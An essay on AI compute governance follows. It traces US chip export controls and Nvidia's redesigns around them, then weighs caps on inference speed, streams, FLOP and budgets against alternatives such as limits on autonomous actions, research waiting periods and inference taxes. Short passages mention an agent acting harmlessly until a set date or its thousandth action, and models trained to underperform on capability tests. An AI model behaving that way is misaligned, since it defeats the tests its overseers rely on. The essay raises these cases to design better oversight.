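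A lower tier covered less powerful chips. According to Export Compliance Daily, it applied to chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a TPP of 2,368, 32 points below the lower tier's limit. It uses a cut-down version of the H100's processor, with an area of about 814 mm², so its density is about 2.9. To stay within the limits, Nvidia gave up 85 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed. But the rule no longer restricted interconnect bandwidth, so Nvidia restored it to 900 GB per second. It also gave the H20 more memory bandwidth than the H100.

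### The H20 and the H100 compared

At one byte per parameter, Llama 3 70B takes up 70 GB and fits on either chip. Dividing a chip's memory bandwidth by 70 GB gives the maximum tokens per second for a single stream. The hardware figures below are the commonly reported specifications.

| | H100 | H20 | H20 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic (trillion FLOP/s) | 989 | 148 | 15% |
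| 8-bit arithmetic (trillion FLOP/s) | 1,979 | 296 | 15% |
| Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | 3.3 | 4.0 | 121% |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 96 | 120% |
| Ceiling for one stream (tokens per second) | 47 | 57 | 121% |
| Arithmetic ceiling for all streams (tokens per second) | 14,100 | 2,100 | 15% |

The H20 can do less than a sixth as much arithmetic per second as the H100, yet it can generate a single stream of tokens about a fifth faster. At 57 tokens per second, it performs about 8 trillion operations per second, less than 3 per cent of its 8-bit capacity. The bureau could have cut the H20's arithmetic by another nine-tenths without reducing the maximum speed of one stream. Splitting the model over several chips should also help much as it does with the H100, because the interconnect is equally fast.

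The limit did restrain the total text that many streams could produce together. But a single H100 has only about 10 GB left for the streams' caches, so a provider would have to spread the model over several H100s to reach 14,100 tokens per second per chip.

A chip with slower arithmetic takes longer to process input. In Epoch AI's example of ordinary use, the H20 needs at least 3.8 seconds to process the 8,000 input tokens, and the H100 needs 0.6. The H20 then makes up the time by generating output faster. At the chips' full rated speeds, and ignoring attention, the whole request takes about 21 seconds on the H20 and 22 on the H100.

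### April 2025: memory bandwidth

In December 2024, before the United States controlled the H20, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added high-bandwidth memory, the type used in AI chips, to its list of controlled goods. Nvidia could still sell the H20 with this memory already inside.

On 9 April 2025, almost 17 months after the 2023 rule took effect, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 as well. Nvidia (2025) disclosed that the requirement also applied to any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that buyers might use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer, not that the chips could generate text quickly. Verdict (2025), citing Bloomberg, described the H20 as weaker than Nvidia's best chips for training but suitable for inference.

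Regulating one chip at a time also has limits when chips are combined into supercomputers. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* quotes a group that believed Tencent, a Chinese technology company, had installed H20s in a facility that trained a large model. The group thought this very likely broke a separate restriction on supercomputers, even though Nvidia had designed each chip to comply with the export limits.

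The new restriction soon changed. Fortune (2025) reported that by late July 2025 the government was signalling it might allow H20 sales again as part of a trade truce with China.

### January 2026: a numerical limit on memory

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the technical conditions. From 15 January 2026, the bureau would review applications case by case if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. A chip had to be below both limits to qualify for this easier review, whereas in 2022 it could escape control by staying below either of the limits then in force.

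These limits were much looser than the earlier ones. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a vendor's blog post, gives the H200 a TPP of 15,832 and a memory bandwidth of 4.8 TB per second. The post *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China* calls the H200 six times more powerful than the H20. That is roughly right for arithmetic, but the H200's memory bandwidth is only a fifth higher, so the maximum speed for one stream of Llama 3 70B rises from 57 to 69 tokens per second. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,800, just below the limit. The government seems to have fitted these limits to existing chips, since the rule names both the H200 and the MI325X as examples.

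The rule also made it harder to design a new chip around the limits. It covered only chips already on sale in the United States, and the total processing performance of a product's exports to China could be at most half that of the manufacturer's shipments of it to American customers. A chip made only for China would have no American sales, so its export limit would be zero. Before each shipment, an independent laboratory in the United States had to check the chips' specifications, though it could test a sample rather than every chip.

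The memory limit still has a gap because it counts only traffic to DRAM, the usual type of memory outside the processor. Cerebras' wafers hold a model's parameters in a different type of memory, so most of their memory bandwidth would not count. A whole wafer does far too much arithmetic to fall below the TPP limit. But a smaller chip of similar design could generate text very quickly and still qualify for case-by-case review if it was already on sale.

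### November 2026: rented computing power

All these limits applied to chips shipped to a buyer, but Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the October 2023 rule prohibited exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China but did not explicitly mention renting out computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of AI chips. The bureau now maintains that the 2023 rule prohibited such rentals all along.

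The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a data centre anywhere in the world to get authorisation if it uses controlled chips to provide a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another listed country. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the total includes linked data centres that share resources or workloads, and that the requirement can arise after the chips are sold, if the data centre starts to serve such a company. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops.

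The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports an estimate that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s. For 16-bit operations, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, slightly below the level at which Aguirre would require operators to report.

The threshold again measures only arithmetic performance. About 5,000 H20s would also add up to 12 million TPP, but they would have eight times as much memory bandwidth as 750 H100s. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay outside the chip categories that the new rule covers, so H20s might not count towards the threshold unless the bureau issued a specific order. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) described it as in force on 1 December. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise it.

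### How much the controls achieved

An export control can leave one measure of a chip's speed untouched and still have a large effect on another. To match the arithmetic speed of 1,000 H100s, a Chinese company would have needed about 6,700 H20s, along with the buildings and electricity to run them, which is a serious cost when training a large model. Many American lawmakers, however, consider the controls too weak and full of loopholes, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

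The affected companies also behaved as if the controls mattered. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. Companies that could have bought chips at home rented them abroad instead. When the H20 began to need a licence, Nvidia (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. It had already sold $4.6 billion worth of the chips that quarter.

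Nvidia's losses show that the controls changed what it could sell, but they don't show how much the controls slowed Chinese AI. Renting made up for some of the missing chips, and nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have built without the controls. There is much stronger evidence that the rules restricted the supply of arithmetic capacity than that they restricted any particular use of AI.

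### From chips to running services

A regulator who capped token rates, sessions or context length should expect the same kind of redesign. Nvidia responded to each rule by reducing what the government measured and preserving or improving other measures of speed. Later additions to the rules did close specific gaps. A limit on performance density addressed clusters of small chips, and the licence requirement of April 2025 covered the H20's memory bandwidth. But when the government dropped the interconnect limit in 2023, Nvidia could bring back the fast links it had removed a year earlier, so regulators should be careful about replacing one measure with another.

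The government took 13 months to close the gap for the A800 and H800, almost 17 for the H20 and three years for rented chips. AI services change much faster than that. The government imposed the April 2025 order by notifying Nvidia directly instead of first publishing a new rule, which suggests one way to save time. A regulator with similar powers could order a provider to stop exploiting a gap while the regulator drafted a general limit.

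Limits on AI services would be harder to verify than limits on chips were. A manufacturer fixes a chip's main specifications before selling it, so a laboratory can test a sample and expect the result to hold for years. A provider can change its token rate, batch size or number of sessions from hour to hour, so regulators would need continuous records or attested software instead of a single test.

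The same flexibility would make a tighter limit easier to apply. The H20s that Nvidia delivered before April 2025 kept their full memory bandwidth after the rules changed, whereas a provider could apply a lower token cap to all its models on the day the cap took effect.

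## Do combined limits close the gaps?

Regulators could respond to each workaround by adding another limit. Suppose a rule starts by limiting each stream to 50 output tokens per second and each person or organisation to 1,000 simultaneous streams across everything they control.

Capping both the number of streams and their speed makes each cap harder to get around. If only the number of streams were limited, an operator could buy a service that writes 750 tokens per second and share each stream among 15 tasks. If only speed were limited, the operator could run any number of copies. Under both caps, 1,000 streams at 50 tokens per second each can produce at most 50,000 tokens per second. But the operator can still use a larger model, give it more to read, do more hidden computation for each written token and keep the system running indefinitely.

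### Adding a cap on FLOP/s

Suppose the rule also limits the operator to 10^16 FLOP/s. Since each token takes about 2N FLOP, the largest model the operator can use has

N ≤ 10^16 ÷ (2 × S × r)

active parameters, ignoring input and attention. At 50 tokens per second, this gives:

| Streams | Largest model (active parameters) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 billion |
| 100 | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 10 trillion |

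The operator now has to choose between many streams and a large model, but that doesn't necessarily make the system safer. The teamwork experiments described earlier all used fewer than 100 agents, so someone with a hard problem might give up 900 streams for a model ten times as large.

The new cap counts the computation used for reading as well. In Epoch AI's example of ordinary use, a model reads eight tokens for each one it writes. If none of the text it reads is cached, the cap would allow 1,000 streams at full speed only for models with up to 11 billion active parameters. It also counts the computation a model uses when it repeats its layers before writing a token.

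However, it counts these things only in total. An operator that runs a single stream could use the whole 10^16 FLOP/s on that stream. At 50 tokens per second, that is 2 × 10^14 FLOP per output token, a thousand times what a model with 100 billion active parameters normally needs.

A cap of 10^13 FLOP/s on each stream would close this gap, because a stream running at 50 tokens per second could then use at most 100 billion active parameters, however many other streams were running. On its own, such a cap would not distinguish a small, fast model from a large, slow one, but here the token cap already limits speed. But a model of that size needs 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP to read 8,000 tokens of input, so a user would wait 160 seconds for the first word of an answer. Regulators would have to exempt some input processing from the cap, which would let operators move work back into the input.

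### Adding a total budget

The three original caps still allow about 4.3 billion output tokens a day. A weekly budget of 1 billion output tokens would cut that by about 97%. An operator could use up the budget in five and a half hours at full speed, or run 33 streams all week.

A rate cap has to be high enough for busy periods, so it permits that level of activity all the time. A weekly budget allows busy periods but not constant activity at that level. It also counts everything the operator does in a week, so nobody has to decide where one task ends. But it can only delay a large project, not prevent it. A program that requires 10 billion tokens would take just over nine weeks to write instead of 2.3 days.

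Under a token budget alone, the operator could switch to a larger model on fewer streams and do more computation each week. A second budget of 2 × 10^20 FLOP would prevent this. It is enough for a billion tokens from a model with 100 billion active parameters, but only 100 million tokens from one with 1 trillion. The token budget would still be needed, because a model with 10 billion active parameters could write 10 billion tokens within the FLOP budget.

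### Adding a context cap

The FLOP/s cap already makes long contexts costly. For each new token, attention takes roughly

4 × layers × width × L

Attention takes about 4 × layers × width × context length FLOP per token, where width is how many numbers the model uses to represent a token. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and a width of 8,192. If a model built like it had a million tokens in its context, attention would take 2.6 × 10^12 FLOP per token, almost 20 times as much as the rest of the model. The operator could then run only about 72 streams at 50 tokens per second. Models with forms of attention that need less computation could run more.

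If regulators limited context to 100,000 tokens, the same operator could run about 500 streams, so the context cap would let the operator produce more text under the FLOP/s cap.

The other caps do little to stop an operator from working around the context cap. In the earlier example, recursive calls covered 2 million tokens with a small context window. A model with 100 billion active parameters could read that much in about 40 seconds at 10^16 FLOP/s, and 1,000 streams would be more than enough for the 273 calls. The operator would mainly lose accuracy on work that involves comparing details from many places.

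A context cap would therefore add very little to this rule, and a log of what passes between calls would give supervisors the same checkpoints.

### Gaps that no combination closes

**More capability from the same computation.** Every limit in the rule counts a token from a 2026 model the same as one from a much better 2028 model, so the rule would become looser as methods improved. The caps would also give developers another reason to seek better methods, since companies could no longer grow by adding chips. Lowering the caps each year would compensate only if regulators could measure progress and respond in time.

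**Several legal operators.** A rule based on control would count a company together with its subsidiaries, but it would miss independent companies that work together. Suppose a client divides a program among 20 contractors, each running 1,000 streams. No contractor breaks the rule and the client runs no AI, yet the project uses 20,000 streams and up to 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Regulators could attribute the contractors' AI use to the client, but then any large company that buys services from many suppliers might exceed the caps without knowing it.

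Osogami proposes that agents working together report their actions to one another, so that a limit could apply to the whole group. He acknowledges that he has no solution for agents that collaborate by chance.

Combined limits would not cover chips that regulators don't know about. A cap of 10^16 16-bit operations per second corresponds to about ten H100s at full rated speed. An operator at the cap could double its capacity with ten more chips in an unregistered room, and inspectors would be unlikely to find them. Making the rule a hundred times looser would raise the cap to about 1,000 H100s, which are much harder to hide, but it would also allow 100,000 streams and 430 billion tokens a day. A strict rule would therefore probably be hard to enforce by inspecting buildings. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, calls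 chips outside an international agreement "dark compute" and recommends acting early to prevent much of it from accumulating.

### What the combined rule would cost

Many harmless jobs need far more computation than dangerous ones. Suppose a national archive wants summaries of 10 million documents, with 5,000 tokens of input and 500 of output for each. A model with 100 billion active parameters would need 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, which would take about 13 days at the FLOP/s cap. The summaries would total 5 billion tokens, so the weekly token budget would stretch the job to more than four weeks, and the weekly FLOP budget would stretch it to about a year.

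Models needed at least 30 million tokens for the 20-hour computer security exercise mentioned earlier. A weekly limit of a billion tokens would allow 33 such attempts, and probably many more, because much of an agent's token count is repeated input. The rule would delay the archive for a year but still give a competent attacker enough tokens for many attempts.

Regulators could make the budgets tight enough to restrain the attacker, but then hardly anyone could use AI for long documents or large programs. A company with 5,000 employees, each running one agent, would already exceed the stream cap.

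The rule is also complicated, with caps on speed, streams and FLOP/s, plus two weekly budgets. For each, regulators would have to choose an averaging period and decide whose use to add together. Small companies would need software and legal advice to know whether they were complying, while the largest AI companies could spread the cost over millions of customers.

Several measurements do make false reports easier to notice. If a provider reports 50,000 tokens per second from a model with 100 billion active parameters, generating them should take about 10^16 FLOP/s, plus whatever the input requires. If sensors on the chips measure five times as much, the provider may be hiding streams or using a larger model. It could also be processing an unusually large amount of input that day, so inspectors would need the input records before accusing anyone.

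Regulators would have to revise the FLOP/s cap and the budgets regularly as models improved. A speed cap meant to let people follow an agent's work could stay the same for longer, because people's reading speed changes very little.

### Limiting autonomous actions instead

Osogami gives four reasons why regulating inference compute would be insufficient. Three came up earlier: different organisations can run the same agent, stored results make it unclear when a run ends, and an agent can learn to skip reasoning it used to need. The fourth is that researchers know much less about how ability grows with inference compute than with training compute, and the relation varies with the method, the task and the model. All four also apply to a combination of caps. For instance, regulators wouldn't know exactly what ability 10^16 FLOP/s corresponds to.

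The best argument for Osogami's alternative, a limit on consecutive actions without human involvement, is that an agent affects the world through its actions, and its own software can record them. Regulators can't list every dangerous situation in advance, because nobody can observe the complete state of the world in which an agent operates, but developers decide which actions the agent can take. He suggests that developers submit a list of permitted actions, a limit on autonomous sequences and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The count could exclude tokens and include only actions with outside effects, such as calls to other software. An agent that controls physical equipment could have a lower limit than one that only produces text.

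The main difficulty is that a single action can do almost anything if it runs a program the agent has just written. Osogami answers that an agent isn't ready for deployment if its possible actions are too open-ended to check individually. This position is consistent, but it would probably exclude most coding agents now in use.

Evidence from short sequences may also be misleading. Osogami himself warns that an agent could behave harmlessly until a predetermined date. Similarly, an agent that waited until its thousandth action to cause harm would pass every test of up to 999 actions, and regulators would treat those results as grounds for allowing the thousandth.

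Still, a limit on actions supports supervision more directly than a cap on tokens per second, because it guarantees that a person has a chance to intervene, while slower output only gives them time to do so. Regulators worried about very capable systems would also want some limit on the computation behind each action.

### Limiting AI research instead

The AI Futures Project proposes restricting what AI companies use their compute for. Companies might have to devote at least 70 per cent of their compute to outside customers and 25 per cent to safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable.

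Safety research and capabilities research are hard to tell apart, so companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used this share to improve its models would bear the full cost and give the benefits to its competitors. Publishing so much could also make the research less useful, because companies would avoid testing their secret production methods. The group therefore suggests starting with a safety share of about 5 per cent and raising it once the arrangements work.

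These shares wouldn't affect customers, so the archive could process its documents at full speed. They would apply only to a few large companies, which could have auditors on site. But a company limited to 5 per cent of its chips could still do ten times as much research by building ten times as many data centres. It could also ask a customer to generate training data and sell it back. To prevent this, the group would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data from outside or to train on customers' data.

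Another of the group's proposals would require companies doing AI research to use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The faster AI progressed, the further behind these models would be, so the restriction would be strongest when progress was most dangerous. The public would also probably get a new model before its developer could use it for AI research. Auditors would have to decide which uses counted as AI research, though the group thinks they could learn to do this.

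The group recognises that a fixed share of compute would slow progress mostly at lower levels of capability, when delay matters less. It would prefer to have independent assessors estimate each company's risk, with a limit of perhaps a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month. Such a limit would be less crude than a share of compute and would reward companies for making their systems safer. But it would be harder to verify, and it would depend on judgements that companies could influence and governments could abuse.

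Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a shorter delay than nine months. In September, he called for companies to improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). On 30 November, he proposed legislation that would include "speed limits" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). After training a new frontier model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve future models; the limits would not apply to tokens per second. He recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic will start with 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

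The case for a wait is that AI is already speeding up its own development. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. A wait interrupts this feedback directly, while customers can keep using the models they have. It also doesn't require anyone to decide how much computation is dangerous.

The proposed wait may be too short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and found that a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These figures depend on a single forecasting model of a very uncertain process, but they are far below the extra year or two that Amodei had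 hoped for in September. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

Outsiders would also have trouble checking the wait. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic exempts safety work and decides for itself what counts as safety work. Evaluators inside the company could examine those decisions, but thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that companies are giving them the full access they promised.

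annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, had suggested a partial solution earlier in November. The developer would send an auditor a *hash*, a short code calculated from a model's exact parameters, and could use that model only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. If the developer changed the model, the hash would no longer match. The auditor would still need records of the company's computing jobs to know whether anyone had used the model early.

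Amodei also wants regulators to be able to stop a model whose safety measures haven't kept up with its capabilities. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei now prefers this to a limit on research compute because it rewards companies for making models safer. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

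A capability limit addresses the largest gap in the combined rule, because a more efficient model would reach the limit sooner. But it relies on tests, and a company might train its models to do badly on them. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could detect this by training the model further on the tested skills and reviewing the company's research. Even a perfect test of one model wouldn't determine how many copies an operator should run or how fast they should run.

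### Taxing inference instead

A government could also tax inference by the token or by the FLOP. Users who valued inference most would pay the tax and keep using it, while others would use less. Nobody would have to wait for a permit or define a task. The government could raise the tax gradually if AI was replacing workers too quickly, and spend the revenue on helping those workers.

A tax works less well against deliberate misuse. The security tests that allowed 50 million tokens per run cost about $10 each on average, so a 100 per cent tax would add only about $10. If an attacker used someone else's account, the victim would pay the tax. A tax high enough to discourage attackers would make the archive's project unaffordable.

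A tax on tokens would favour large models and a tax on FLOP would favour small ones, just as caps would. Companies would also have to pay tax on their own agents' work, which they don't bill to anyone. A tax is therefore best suited to harms that grow gradually with total use, such as job losses, and it could be used alongside caps on agents.

### Which approaches need the same meters?

| Approach | Records needed | Limits that use similar records |
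|---|---|---|
| Limit on autonomous actions | Each agent's actions and any human involvement | Simultaneous sessions and task budgets |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | The compute and purpose of each job | FLOP/s and FLOP budgets |
| Nine-month lag or waiting period | When each model finished training, and which model each research job used | Task budgets, through the log of jobs |
| Capability limit | Test results for internal and public models | None, though testers would have to record the token budget |
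| Tax on inference | Tokens or FLOP for each customer, including internal use | Aggregate token rate, FLOP/s and total budgets |

A log of each job's model, compute, owner and purpose would cover much of this table, although the limit on actions would also need records from the software that runs the agents. A government that hadn't yet chosen between these approaches could require the log first. None of the alternatives requires measuring the speed of a single stream, so a cap on token rate would need its own measurements, such as timings from a clock in the provider's server software.

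### Caps for everyone, caps for agents, or licences

The simplest design would apply the same caps to every AI system. Operators couldn't avoid the caps by calling an agent something else. But the caps would also cover translation, search and the archive's summaries, so regulators would come under pressure to raise them until they no longer restrained anyone.

A narrower rule could cover only autonomous agents, meaning systems whose output can affect things outside the system without a person approving it. The archive would be exempt if its summaries only went into a file for staff to read. An operator couldn't avoid the rule by having a chatbot write commands and ordinary software carry them out, because the commands would still take effect without approval.

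However, approval could become a formality. An employee might approve a batch of 10,000 fraudulent letters with one click. Regulators could require separate approval for each recipient or each important action, but people who approve hundreds of actions a day tend to stop reading them. Exempting systems that only produce text would also exempt a large system that designs a weapon and gives a person the instructions. Capability tests and restrictions on what the model may answer would have to address that danger, since a rule for agents would not cover it.

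Licences could make either design more flexible by letting an operator apply to raise one cap while staying within the others. For example, a security team that has to respond to attacks quickly could get a licence for 750 tokens per second on each of 20 streams. This would give the team the speed it needed without letting it run a large swarm. Together the streams would write 15,000 tokens per second, well below the original total of 50,000, and the cap of 10^16 FLOP/s would still allow a model with 333 billion active parameters. If the licence also relaxed the FLOP budget, the token budget would last about 18 hours at that rate.

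Other users need more than one change. If regulators allowed the company with 5,000 employees to run 5,000 streams, and all of them wrote at once at 50 tokens per second, the unchanged FLOP/s cap would limit it to a model with 20 billion active parameters. Regulators would have to raise that cap too, and probably both budgets. The archive would need higher budgets but could stay within the FLOP/s cap if it could wait 13 days. So lifting one cap at a time works well for people who need speed or long projects, but less well for organisations that need many agents.

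Separate licences can also multiply an operator's permitted output. If an operator obtained a licence for 750 tokens per second per stream and later another for 10,000 streams, its permitted output would rise from 50,000 to 7.5 million tokens per second, 150 times the original amount. Regulators would therefore have to consider all of an operator's licences together. They could also tie each licence to a named model and purpose, so that the security team couldn't use its fast streams for AI research.

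Some users couldn't wait for an ordinary application, but the emergency procedure in annawang's proposal could be adapted for them. It would let an auditor authorise one named model for early use against a specific incident, and a public body would later confirm or revoke the decision. With caps, a defender could get fast streams the same way during an attack and lose them when it ended.
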